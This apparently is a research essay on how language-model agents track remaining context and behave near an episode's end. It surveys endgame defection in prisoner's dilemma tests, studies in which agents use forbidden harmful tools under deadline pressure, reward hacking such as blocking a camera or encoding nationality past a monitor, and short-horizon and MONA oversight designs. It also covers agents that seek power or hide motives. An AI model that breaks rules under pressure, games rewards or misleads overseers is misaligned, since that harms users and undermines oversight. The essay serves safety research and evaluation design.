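Some Claude models are automatically shown how much context they have left. Anthropic's *Context windows* says these models receive the size of the window at the start and, after each tool call, the number of tokens used and remaining. Sonnet 4.5 is one of them, so its wrong estimates in Devin are puzzling. It would have had to guess between updates, but that alone doesn't explain why its guesses were always too low.

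Most newer models, including Opus 4.7 and its successors, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1, no longer receive this display. A developer can instead set a task budget, which gives the model a running countdown. Anthropic's *Task budgets* lists support for it up to Claude Fable 5.2. The budget is advisory, so the model may overrun it to finish an action. A separate hard cap limits each response. The minimum budget is 20,000 tokens.

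The countdown covers only tokens that are new to the model, so the history that the program resends at each step doesn't count again. In the documentation's example, an agent with a budget of 100,000 tokens uses 5,000 on its first step, 6,800 on its second and 7,200 on its third, which leaves 81,000.

Even this display can be wrong. If the developer's own program summarises the history without passing on how much the agent has already used, the countdown restarts from the full total and is too high. A follow-up request from the user should start a fresh budget, but for now the countdown still subtracts earlier history that remains in the context. The agent may then reasonably wrap up early because the number it received was too low.

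The behavior of late-2026 models near a limit is less well documented than the information they receive. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists early stopping in long agent prompts as a topic for Haiku 5.5 and finishing long tasks as one for Fable 5.1, so developers still have to watch for unfinished work. The list doesn't attribute either topic to a misjudged limit. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a promotional page, presents Cognition as willing to let Claude Fable 5 work through the night, whereas Cognition had complained about Sonnet 4.5. Neither page includes a measurement of whether the agent can track how much room it has left. The experiments on negotiation and the Tower of Hanoi used models from 2025, so developers who depend on this ability in a newer model should test that model.

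### Building a test

A useful test has to separate what the agent knows about its limit from what it does about it:

1. Make sure that the task fits. Run it without a stated limit and record how much the agent uses. Anthropic suggests starting from the 99th percentile of that usage when choosing a budget. If the task doesn't fit, giving up may be the right decision.
2. Ask for estimates before and during the work. Before the agent starts, ask how many tokens or seconds the task will take. Later, pause at several points, make a copy of the run and ask the copy how much is left. Asking the original could prompt it to start keeping count, as the instruction in the negotiation experiment did.
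3. Compare a limit stated once with an accurate countdown. If the countdown changes behaviour, add a version that repeats only the total, to see how much of the change comes from the reminder.
4. Repeat the task with a limit in steps or messages. An agent that fails here too has a problem other than telling the time.
5. Change the displayed limit and leave the real one alone. With 100,000 tokens left, show one copy of the agent the true figure and another a figure of 10,000. If only the second starts to cut corners, the display is the cause. If both do, the agent is relying on something else, such as the length of the conversation so far, and correcting the display won't help.

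## Testing conduct when a language-model agent knows the end is near

An agent that can track its time limit can also exploit it. Much of the evidence on whether language models do so comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where betraying the other player in the last round always earns a higher score than cooperating.

Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In the usual version, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, defecting earns a player more points whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). Repeating the game gives the players a reason to cooperate, because a player who defects now can expect retaliation in the next round.

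In a ten-round game, nothing follows round 10, so theory predicts that both players will defect in that round. If both will defect in round 10, cooperating in round 9 earns nothing later, so they should defect there too, and so on back to round 1. This backward induction works only if each player expects the other to reason the same way.

The best play is different against an opponent that follows a fixed rule. Tit-for-tat, for example, cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move. Over ten rounds against it, a player earns 14 points by always defecting, 30 by always cooperating, and the maximum of 32 by cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth.

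### Ten rounds with a known end

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The analysis of endings uses 7,668 ten-round sequences from the games about cooperation, which include four versions of the prisoner's dilemma. The prompt stated the total number of rounds, the current round and both players' previous moves. It labelled the options with neutral letters, such as J and F, instead of "cooperate" and "defect", so that the labels would not show which option was cooperative.

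| Model | Cooperation in round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 | Sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% | 72 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 64.8% | 56.3% | 71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% | 87 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0.0% | 61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0.0% | 56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% | 68 |
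| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.8% | 5.5% | 1.0% | 616 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 378 |

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated at least 54% of the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth. Affonso reads this as building up trust in order to exploit it. The model's written reasoning fits that reading: it often mentions trust and reputation until round 9, then switches to words like "strategic" and "defect". But the model may simply have been playing for the highest score. The first seven models in the table played only against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, and the highest-scoring reply to tit-for-tat is to cooperate for nine rounds and then defect.

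Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of its last rounds. People typically cooperate in 10% to 20% of theirs, but they were playing other people, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. The 57% also depends heavily on the opponents. Across all rounds, the model cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 5% of the time after its opponent had defected. The fall in its cooperation rate from 100% in round 1 to 56% in round 9 therefore probably reflects how many opponents had started defecting by then.

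The change from round 9 to round 10 is a better measure of how the end affects cooperation. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 show no drop, while Sonnet 4.5 loses nearly half its cooperation. GPT-4.1's cooperation drops almost as sharply as Gemini 3 Pro's, so the pattern isn't limited to Google's models. GPT-5 Nano defects in every round, so the effect of the end can't be measured from its last round. Constant defection is a poor strategy against tit-for-tat, earning 14 points instead of 32.

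Affonso suggests that the Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, since they cite fairness and mutual benefit in their reasoning even in round 10. The models may instead just not be applying backward induction to such choices, which the study can't rule out.

The samples for the frontier models are small, with one trial for each combination of game and opponent. A note in the paper gives counts as low as 7 sequences per model, but the percentages fit only the larger counts in the table. For example, 56.9% is 41 out of 72, and no whole number out of 7 gives it. With 72 sequences, the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from about 45% to 68%. For Gemini 3 Pro, with 0 out of 61, the upper limit is about 6%. Chance therefore probably doesn't explain the gap, even allowing for sequences that share the same games and opponents. The figures also pool different games. In one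 of them, players harvest a shared resource that collapses if they take too much, and theory doesn't predict that they will take as much as they can, even in the last round.

Results for one version of a model poorly predict results for the next. Over all rounds, cooperation fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, and rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash. An earlier study, *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025), tested older models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large) in ten-round games with a known end, and also reported a shift towards defection as the games closed.

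### An end that may come after any round

If the players don't know which round is the last, backward induction has nowhere to start. Whether cooperation pays then depends on how likely another round is, which game theorists call the shadow of the future. Suppose the opponent cooperates until the first betrayal and then defects for good, and let q be the chance of another round. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if

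3/(1 − q) ≥ 5 + q/(1 − q),

which holds when q is 0.5 or more.

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran tournaments on both sides of this threshold. Language models played the prisoner's dilemma against each other and ten classic strategies, and each match had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after every round. The prompt stated this chance and told the models to maximise their total score. The two more advanced models cooperated at these rates:

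| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Gemini became less cooperative when games were likely to end sooner, but OpenAI's GPT-4o mini did not. The tournaments added copies of successful players and removed unsuccessful ones. When the chance of ending was 75%, Gemini grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16, while GPT-4o mini was gone by the third of five phases.

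GPT-4o mini's cooperation rate may have risen to 95.7% because matches in that tournament lasted only 1.3 rounds on average. About three quarters of all moves were therefore opening moves, made before any opponent had defected, so the rise doesn't necessarily show that a short future made the model more cooperative. The more important result is that its cooperation didn't fall. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and the mix of opponents changed along the way. Small differences in the table therefore mean little, but the drop to 2.2% is too large to dismiss.

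These tournaments test whether a model takes the length of the future into account, but not how it behaves as the end approaches. Their constant chance of ending acts like a discount factor, so the expected time remaining stays the same throughout.

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested several sizes of the open-weight model Qwen 2.5 in one game with both kinds of ending. Four players each received 20 tokens per round for ten rounds. Every token put into a common pot paid 0.4 tokens to each player, so contributing helped the group but cost the contributor 0.6 tokens for each one given. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters and instruction training, gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when told that the game might go on than when told it had a fixed length. The smaller models, and those without instruction training, gave the same either way.

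But even the largest model didn't reason backwards from the end. When Teo explicitly marked the final round, the model still gave its usual amount at all but one of the randomness settings tested. Teo concludes that the model associates an open-ended game with cooperation without working out what the last round allows. Affonso's results show that stronger models can work this out. A model may therefore behave well in a final round only because it hasn't noticed the opportunity to do otherwise, which a more capable successor might notice.

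### Deadlines after which the task has failed

When a prisoner's dilemma game ends, players keep the points they have earned, and nothing afterwards counts. With a deadline, by contrast, unfinished work fails, and any damage done in the rush may matter for years. The games test one cause of late risk-taking described earlier, having little left to lose, while deadlines test another, a safe route that is too slow.

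The difference affects how to interpret a result and what to do about it. More time helps if the agent is cutting corners to meet a deadline. If the agent is exploiting the end, more time only postpones the problem, and a better remedy is to count what happens afterwards. Even then, an agent under a deadline might accept later damage in order to finish.

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) puts agents under several kinds of pressure, including time. Each of the 979 scenarios gives the agent a task, a safe tool and a harmful one. The instructions say that both tools would complete the task, but forbid the harmful one and describe the damage it would do. The safe tool then fails every time with an error that the agent can't fix. The pressure increases over twelve messages. For time pressure, the deadline shrinks from more than six months to less than 60 minutes.

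As the deadline changes, the messages also raise the share of operations that a delay would affect from under 5% to over 95%, offer more resources and announce closer monitoring. They start as automated notices and then come from increasingly senior people, up to executives and board members. An agent that gives in at the twelfth message may be responding to any of these changes.

Sehwag and colleagues tested twelve models and found that, on average, agents used the harmful tool in 18.6% of scenarios without pressure and 46.9% with it. Each of the six types of pressure raised the rate. These types included money, scarce resources and threats to replace the agent, so the averages don't measure the effect of time alone.

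Full runs add chances to fail as well as pressure, so comparing them with runs without pressure doesn't isolate the effect of pressure. A run without pressure has one stage of up to 12 turns, while a full run has 13 such stages, and a single use of the harmful tool at any point counts as a failure. If every stage carried the same risk as the first, r, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − (1 − r)¹³. Repetition alone would produce a lower rate if some scenarios are riskier than others, so the formula gives a rough upper limit for its effect.

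| Model | Harmful tool used, no pressure | Harmful tool used, with pressure | Most that repetition alone would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 39% |

Only Gemini 2.0 Flash clearly exceeds the limit, so something in the later stages must have made it more likely to give in. For the other three, repetition could explain the whole rise. More than 90% of GPT-4o's harmful calls came immediately after a new message, which Sehwag and colleagues take as a sign that pressure overrides safety. But GPT-4o also gave up at about half of the stages, and each new message got it working again. A control with twelve neutral reminders would show how much the content of the messages matters.

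When asked directly, the models identified the harmful tool as prohibited more than 99% of the time, so ignorance of the rules doesn't explain the failures.

Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, measured both success and safety. They added strict rules to 1,000 tasks in travel planning, web browsing, tool use and medicine, and the agent often couldn't reach the goal without breaking a rule. They call the resulting tension agentic pressure.

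| Model | Rules followed, low pressure | Rules followed, high pressure | Goals reached, low pressure | Goals reached, high pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.1% | 54.5% | 60.9% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2% | 46.8% | 66.3% | 58.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 43.1% | 39.7% | 48.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.8% | 32.8% | 12.2% | 11.6% |

Jiang and Tang argue that agents trade safety for success. GPT-4o's results fit this, but Gemini 2.5 Pro broke more rules and reached fewer goals. Giving GPT-4o more prominent instructions to follow the rules, or telling it to criticise its own plan first, didn't help. A filter that gave the planning model a summary of the situation, without the urgent language and raw error messages, reduced Gemini's drop in rule-following from 22 points to 13 but made little difference for GPT-4o.

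Here too, deadlines are combined with urgent language, failing tools and impossible tasks, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of time. One pair of examples comes closer to a controlled comparison. An agent had to get a traveller to Tokyo by 09:00 without flying, but the fastest train would arrive five hours late. When the request stressed urgency, the agent booked a flight "as an exception". Without the urgent language, it explained that no permitted route was available and stopped.

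Both versions had the same deadline, so the deadline itself can't explain the difference. Similarly, in the negotiation experiments described earlier, a note urging the agents to hurry produced more deals than an exact countdown. One pair of examples proves little, but it suggests that some of what looks like a response to time pressure is a response to tone.

### Designing a near-the-end test

A good test keeps the task the same and changes only when the episode ends. Suppose an agent has to move customer records to a new server, which takes 15 steps. Its instructions require a backup first, which takes another 20 steps. Skipping the backup saves a small fee, but the records are lost if the old server fails, which could happen at any time, even weeks later.

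| Steps left, as stated | Do the backup and the move both fit? | When the agent's score is final |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | Yes | At the stop |
| 40 | Yes | At the stop |
| Not stated (40 in fact) | Yes | At the stop |
| 40 | Yes | A month later |
| 25 | No | A month later |

If the agent skips the backup more often with 40 steps left than with 200, it is probably exploiting the end. If it skips just as often in the hidden version, the stated end isn't the reason. Scoring the outcome a month later should also reduce the skipping if the agent was counting on escaping the consequences. Comparing 40 and 25 steps in the last two rows isolates the effect of the deadline, because the damage counts in both and only the time to do the job properly differs. These tests all assume that the agent can track its limit, which needs a separate check.

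The versions should also start from the same history. Jiang and Tang found in a preliminary test that agents broke more rules in runs of over 50 steps, even with no deadline. An agent that misbehaves at step 90 of 100 may therefore be affected by the length of the run so far rather than by the approaching end. The tester can separate these effects by copying a run at one point and changing only the notice about the remaining time. The copies should get the same number of turns and messages before their results are compared. The notice should also keep the same tone, with urgent language tested separately.

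Scoring only harm is misleading because an agent that does nothing causes none. Scoring only success is also misleading. Jiang and Tang count a goal as reached even if the agent broke a rule, and for impossible tasks they count a well-explained refusal as success. Reporting four outcomes separately is clearer: finished within the rules, finished by breaking them, stopped and explained why, and ran out of time. With 25 steps left, the agent should stop and explain why. PropensityBench never lets the safe tool work, so it can't show how an agent behaves when the deadline is tight but achievable.

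Testers also have to consider whether the model thinks it is being tested. A game with ten numbered rounds and options called J and F is obviously an experiment, and a forbidden tool offered under a deadline may look like one. In PropensityBench, "evaluation awareness" is a type of pressure in which the agent is told that oversight is weak, not a check on whether the agent suspects a test.

Suspicion could distort the comparison as well as the overall level of harm. If a countdown makes the scenario look staged, the agent may behave better near the end for that reason alone. Alarming tool names might also make the agent suspect a test. When Sehwag and colleagues gave the harmful tools innocent names and left the warnings unchanged, average use of those tools rose from 46.9% to 64.2%. Reduced suspicion might explain some of the rise, though they conclude that the models rely on alarming words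 instead of thinking about consequences.

Testers can check whether the model suspected a test by searching its reasoning for remarks about being tested, and by asking a copy of the run afterwards how real the situation seemed. Neither method is conclusive, since a model may suspect a test without mentioning it, and asking may itself prompt the suspicion. If suspicion is more common in one version of the scenario than another, the tester should make the versions equally believable and run them again, because discarding the runs where the model seemed suspicious could make the two groups less comparable.

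Detecting rare harm also requires many runs. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in the harm rate from 5% to 10%, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 430 runs of each version. With 72 runs, the size of Affonso's sample for Claude Opus 4.6, even a result of no harmful runs is compatible with a true rate of about 4%.

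## Judging the harms of a short horizon

An agent that receives no reward after step T has no use for money, access or influence that would only help it later. Some safety researchers have therefore proposed giving powerful AI agents short horizons. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes the reasoning. Deceiving one's trainers means giving up reward now for a better position later, so an agent that never makes this trade should have no reason to deceive them. But such an agent also ignores any damage its actions cause after its horizon ends.

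### Damage that arrives after the stop

Suppose an action causes damage d steps later. If the agent acts at step t, the damage counts only if t + d is at most the horizon T. So damage from actions in the last d steps never counts, and if T is at most d, no damage counts.

With d = 50 and T = 1,000, the agent ignores the damage caused by its actions from step 951 onwards, which are 5% of the total. With T = 20, it ignores the damage caused by every action. Cutting one run of 1,000 steps into 50 episodes of 20 therefore raises the number of such actions from 50 to 1,000. Longer episodes reduce their share, but the agent still ignores the damage caused by the last 50 actions of each episode.

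Two options open to an agent show how a short horizon affects its behaviour. The first is a shortcut that earns 5 points now and causes 10 points of damage 50 steps later. The second is gaining extra access to a computer system, which loses the agent 30 points once and then earns it 1 point on every later step. Future rewards are not discounted.

With T = 1,000, the agent takes the shortcut only in the last 50 steps. Getting the access increases its total reward whenever more than 30 steps follow, so the agent should get it early and would still do so at step 969. With T = 20, the access can earn at most 19 points, which is less than the 30 points the agent gives up to get it, but the shortcut is now worthwhile at every step. The short limit therefore removes both the agent's reason to gather power and its reason to be careful.

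A time limit can preserve most of the agent's caution only if damage shows up sooner than power pays off. If the damage took 10 steps instead of 50, a limit of 30 steps would still make the access pointless, and the agent would avoid the shortcut for the first 20 steps. A designer who wants a short horizon therefore has to estimate both delays. Long episodes bring back the danger the short horizon was meant to remove. Joe Carlsmith (2023) points out in *Scheming AIs* that an agent trained on month-long episodes has an incentive to help seize control of its reward process if that pays off within the month.

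### Carelessness, late gambling and malice

Ignoring delayed damage is different from the late gambling described earlier. The lunging robot risks its remaining reward, while the careless agent loses no reward from the damage it causes. The careless agent behaves the same at step 1 of a 20-step episode as at step 20, so it doesn't need to know the time. Making the damage immediate is one way to tell the two apart. A careless agent then stops taking the shortcut, while a gambler continues because its possible loss was already immediate.

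Carelessness also differs from malice, in which the agent gains from the damage itself. A careless agent gives the damage zero weight, so a penalty slightly larger than the 5 points it gains from the shortcut is enough to stop it. An agent that valued the damage at 20 points would take the shortcut despite a penalty of up to 25.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, draw a related distinction between removing an agent's incentive to cause a change and forbidding the change or giving the agent an incentive to prevent it. An agent that has only lost the incentive is indifferent to the change and may still cause it by accident. They often prefer this indifference. For example, a news recommender shouldn't manipulate its readers, but it also shouldn't stop them from changing their minds after a good argument. Indifference is not enough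 for damage that nobody would accept, such as poisoned drinking water.

### Comparing the designs

The table shows when an agent would give in to each temptation under four designs: a known end, a hidden end, bootstrapping past the end, and reward based on an overseer's judgement of the future.

| Design | Takes the shortcut | Gets the extra access |
|---|---|---|
| Known end, 1,000 steps | In the last 50 steps | At any step up to 969 |
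| Known end, 20 steps | At every step | Never |
| Hidden end, 100 steps on average | Never | At any step |
| Hidden end, 20 steps on average | At every step | Never |
| 20-step episodes, bootstrapping with γ = 0.99 | Never, if the estimates are right | At any step |
| Overseer's judgement, one-step horizon | If the overseer counts less than half of the damage | If the overseer values it at more than 30 |

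Hiding the end of an episode, and making it equally likely after every step, works like the discounting described earlier, though Ribera Borrell, Richter and Schütte (2025) note in *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* that the two are equivalent only on average. If episodes last 1,000 steps on average, the agent gives damage 50 steps away 95% of its full weight. It therefore ignores about 5% of the damage overall, as it does with a fixed limit of 1,000 steps, but it now ignores the same share at every step.

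Spreading the problem evenly across the episode is still an improvement. In the last 50 steps before a known end, the agent will take the shortcut for any gain. When the end is hidden, the gain has to exceed 95% of the damage, which rules out most harmful shortcuts. But this benefit disappears when episodes are short. If they average 20 steps, the damage counts for only 8% of its full value, and the agent takes the shortcut every time.

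The shortcut is worthwhile only if the average length is below about 73 steps, and the access only if it is above 31, so no average length prevents both temptations. If the damage took only 10 steps to appear, any average between 15 and 30 steps would prevent both, but with a known end the agent would always be careless in the final stretch. A hidden end is therefore the better choice when damage shows up quickly.

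An agent neglects later harm equally throughout an episode only if the chance of stopping is the same at every step. *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths* (Mandal, Radanović and colleagues, 2023) weights a reward at step h by the probability that the episode lasts at least h steps, whatever the distribution of lengths. Suppose every length from 1 to 1,000 is equally likely. At step 1, damage 50 steps ahead has 95% of the weight of immediate damage. This falls to 50% at step 901 and zero from step 951, so an agent that counts its steps will again become careless near the maximum length. If the probability of lasting at least h steps is instead 1/h², the weight rises from 0.04% at step 1 to 90% at step 950, so the agent becomes more careful as the episode goes on.

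The agent must also have no influence over when the episode ends. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) warns that the equivalence with discounting may be inaccurate if termination depends on states or actions. An agent that can declare its task finished could take the shortcut and stop immediately, before the damage counts, which is worthwhile whenever it expects fewer than 5 further points from continuing.

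If the agent bootstraps past the end of the episode, the last steps are no longer special. With γ = 0.99, damage 50 steps away has a weight of 61% at every step, even if training episodes last only 20 steps. Taking the shortcut then earns 5 points and loses 6.1. But the extra access is now worth 99 points, because the value estimate at the cut-off includes everything it would earn afterwards. The agent again takes later damage into account, but it also regains the long-term incentives that the short horizon was supposed to remove.

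In practice, the agent may regain the incentive to seek extra access without regaining the incentive to avoid delayed damage. If every training episode starts with no damage and ends after 20 steps, the agent never encounters damage that takes 50 steps to appear, so its value estimate can't reflect it. The benefits of extra access show up on the next step and are easy to learn. To correct this, a designer would have to start some episodes with damage already on its way.

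### Letting an overseer judge the future

The fourth design keeps the agent short-sighted and takes the foresight from an overseer. In MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, the agent learns to choose the action a in state s with the highest value of

r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a).

Here r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the approval, which reflects how much the overseer expects the action to improve or worsen what follows. In *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), the overseer can be a person, a hand-written rule or another model, but it must judge the action before seeing what it leads to.

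If the overseer foresees the damage from the shortcut, it deducts 10 points at once, and the shortcut is worth 5 − 10 = −5. The deduction is the same at every step, so the length of the episode no longer matters. If the overseer foresees only 4 of the 10 points of damage, the shortcut is worth 5 − 4 = 1, and the agent takes it at every step.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control the current state, its immediate reward and its approval, but no later state or reward. An agent with ordinary training has an incentive to control every state and reward up to the end of the episode. The MONA agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action. The method also doesn't prevent harmful actions that need no preparation, so each step has to be too small for the agent to do unacceptable damage.

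Their Camera Dropbox experiment tests whether this removes the motive to prepare for later rewards. In a small grid, the agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, and then a camera ends the episode. If the agent blocks the camera first, it can push in a second box and earn the reward twice. Blocking the camera earns nothing by itself, and an agent with a one-step horizon and accurate approval didn't do it. Agents with longer horizons were more likely to block the camera. But when the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well.

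*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures from the data released for a neural-network version. Ordinary training produced an agent that cheated 91.5% of the time, while the MONA agent never cheated and did the intended task 99.9% of the time. The approval in that version was exact, which no real overseer can match. When Heath replaced it with trained classifiers, no cheating appeared, but the best run did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agent had learned very little. The lack of cheating is therefore weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

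Approval can bring back the original problem if it is based on outcomes. In a second experiment, a language model had to summarise a loan application and then accept or reject it without using the applicant's nationality. The researchers tried basing approval on how the decision turned out when a frozen model completed the task. The agent learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summary, so the frozen model could use it. Approval of this kind works much like bootstrapping, since the agent gets credit now for anything that raises the later reward.

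These experiments support the claim that MONA removes the motive to set up later rewards, but none included damage that arrives after the episode, so they don't test whether an overseer would notice a delayed harm. Carlsmith argues that an overseer may correctly judge that a plan will make a company successful in three years but miss its harmful side effects. A reward based on what had happened after three years would reflect those effects. With MONA, the harms an agent neglects depend on what the overseer fails to foresee rather than on when the episode ends.

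One reason for optimism is that judging a step is often easier than inventing it. In one of Carlsmith's examples, somebody wants to earn a billion dollars within a year, legally and ethically, but doesn't know how. An AI that cares only about immediate approval could propose each step, as long as the person can recognise a good one. This fails if the task is too difficult for people to judge the steps.

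The drawback of MONA is that the agent won't learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues mention Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. They advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 because they considered those systems' potential for harm limited. That reasoning weakens as agents gain more access and ability.

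A compromise is to let the agent optimise its rewards over the next M steps plus the overseer's approval at the end. This has the same form as partial-episode bootstrapping, with the overseer's approval replacing the learned value estimate. A larger M usually makes the agent more capable but also leaves more room for plans the overseer would reject.

### When short episodes don't produce a short-sighted agent

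Training an agent on short episodes doesn't guarantee that it will care only about the current one, although the argument so far has assumed that it will. Carlsmith imagines a model trained to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes. It could instead learn the goal "maximize gold coins over all time" and score just as well. Because the training measures nothing after ten minutes, it doesn't directly push the model to care about later coins, but it doesn't necessarily penalize the model for caring about them either.

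A model whose goal includes next week's coins might avoid delayed damage that would reduce them. It would also have a reason to gather power, and perhaps to behave well in training so that nobody changes its goal. OpenAI makes a similar distinction for what it calls reward-seeking. A model may pursue its grader's approval as an end in itself, or only as a way to avoid modification or gain influence later. Either kind of model could score well in short episodes, so high scores there don't show which kind it is.

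*Open Problems with Myopia* proposes a simple test of short-sightedness, in which pressing a button gains the agent 1 point in this episode and loses it 10 in the next. A truly short-sighted agent should press the button, so researchers worried about deception would like to see it do so. But pressing it is also the careless act described in the delay argument, because the agent accepts a loss of 10 points later to gain 1 now. Any agent that passes the test therefore also shows that it would neglect delayed harm.

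A short-sighted agent may also have reasons not to press. If it expects its earlier copies to reason as it does, it may treat its own choice as evidence of theirs. If every copy presses, each one after the first scores 1 − 10 = −9. If none presses, each scores 0, so the agent may hold back even though it cares only about its own episode. An agent may also hold back because it is unsure of the time. Suppose that any agent that presses after step 1,000 loses 10 points. An agent that thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is past that step does better by not pressing. These arguments depend on how an agent reasons about its copies and its situation, and *Open Problems with Myopia* includes no experiments.

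### Selection across episodes

Krueger and colleagues tested whether short-sighted training produces short-sighted behaviour. Their agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its past self. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point now and raises it by 1 point on the next step. With γ = 0, the agent should always defect, because only the current reward counts. Agents trained with the plain REINFORCE method defected almost every time.

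The result changed when the researchers added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A learner that has been cooperating with itself does better in these comparisons, so the method copies it. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, even though each still trained with γ = 0.

Q-learning failed even without selection between learners. In three of five runs with γ = 0, it kept cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time. The agent usually repeats its last action, so cooperation mostly follows cooperation, which earns 0, and defection mostly follows defection, which earns −0.5. The agent attributes this difference in reward to its current action, although it comes from the previous one. So a discount factor of zero doesn't guarantee that an agent will behave as if the future doesn't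 matter.

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues rotated the learners through copies of the environment, so that each learner's investment benefited another learner. This brought cooperation close to the original level in most cases, but cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and very frequent selection. The remedy didn't work well in a more realistic simulation of news recommendation, where population-based training made the recommenders change their users' interests faster and more strongly.

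Carlsmith concludes that a developer can't pick a natural-looking unit, such as a day or a conversation, and assume that the episode ends there. The relevant episode is the period over which training punishes an agent for ignoring consequences. A company may unintentionally lengthen that period to a month if it trains agents on one-hour tasks but keeps the version with the best monthly results. Carlsmith expects this selection between versions to be weaker, in many cases, than the direct updates from training. It also discourages only damage that lowers the monthly results, so harm to outsiders may still not count.

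The agent may also have its own idea of where the episode ends. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes an episode as the set of actions that share a reward. If an agent believes its whole deployment is one long episode, taking control becomes a more plausible way to score well. MONA favours agents that care about a single action over agents that care about the whole episode, but it may produce a mixture of other motives. Redwood Research also expects that even a few long-term goals may come to dominate when an agent reflects on what it wants, because short-term goals give the agent little reason to preserve those same short-term goals.

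### Lasting norms and sudden opportunities

The delay argument also assumes that an agent avoids harm only when the consequences affect its score, but language models may learn to avoid harm more broadly. Carlsmith notes that developers train models to be harmless in fairly short conversations, yet want them to refuse to help with a bomb that won't go off for a decade. The grader marks down an answer that helps immediately, as MONA's overseer would, so the model can learn a norm against the act itself.

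A short episode therefore needn't make a model careless about harms that graders anticipate. The norm may also extend to related harms that no grader thought of, though how far is an empirical question. The Claude models that kept cooperating in final rounds may have learned such a norm. But knowing a rule isn't enough to make a model follow it, since agents in PropensityBench used tools they recognised as forbidden.

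A short horizon also gives little protection against damage that requires no planning. In a 20-step episode, the agent would never give up 30 points for extra access. But suppose an administrator has left a password in a file, and the agent loses 1 point by using it but earns 1 point on every later step. The agent should use it whenever at least two steps follow, and damage that appears after the episode ends won't affect its choice. Redwood Research gives a more extreme case, in which an agent that pursues only its current reward finds a software fault that lets it overwrite that reward.

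An agent that cares only about the current episode is at least easier to detect than one with long-term plans. Redwood Research suggests openly offering an agent control over its own reward in an isolated environment. The short-term agent should accept if it believes the offer, even though its developers may then withdraw the agent from use. An agent that wants influence later has a reason to refuse. Training the agent to refuse may teach it to hide its motives or to stop believing such offers. It is safer to keep passwords and other powerful tools out of reach, because an agent that would never work to obtain them may still use them if it finds them.
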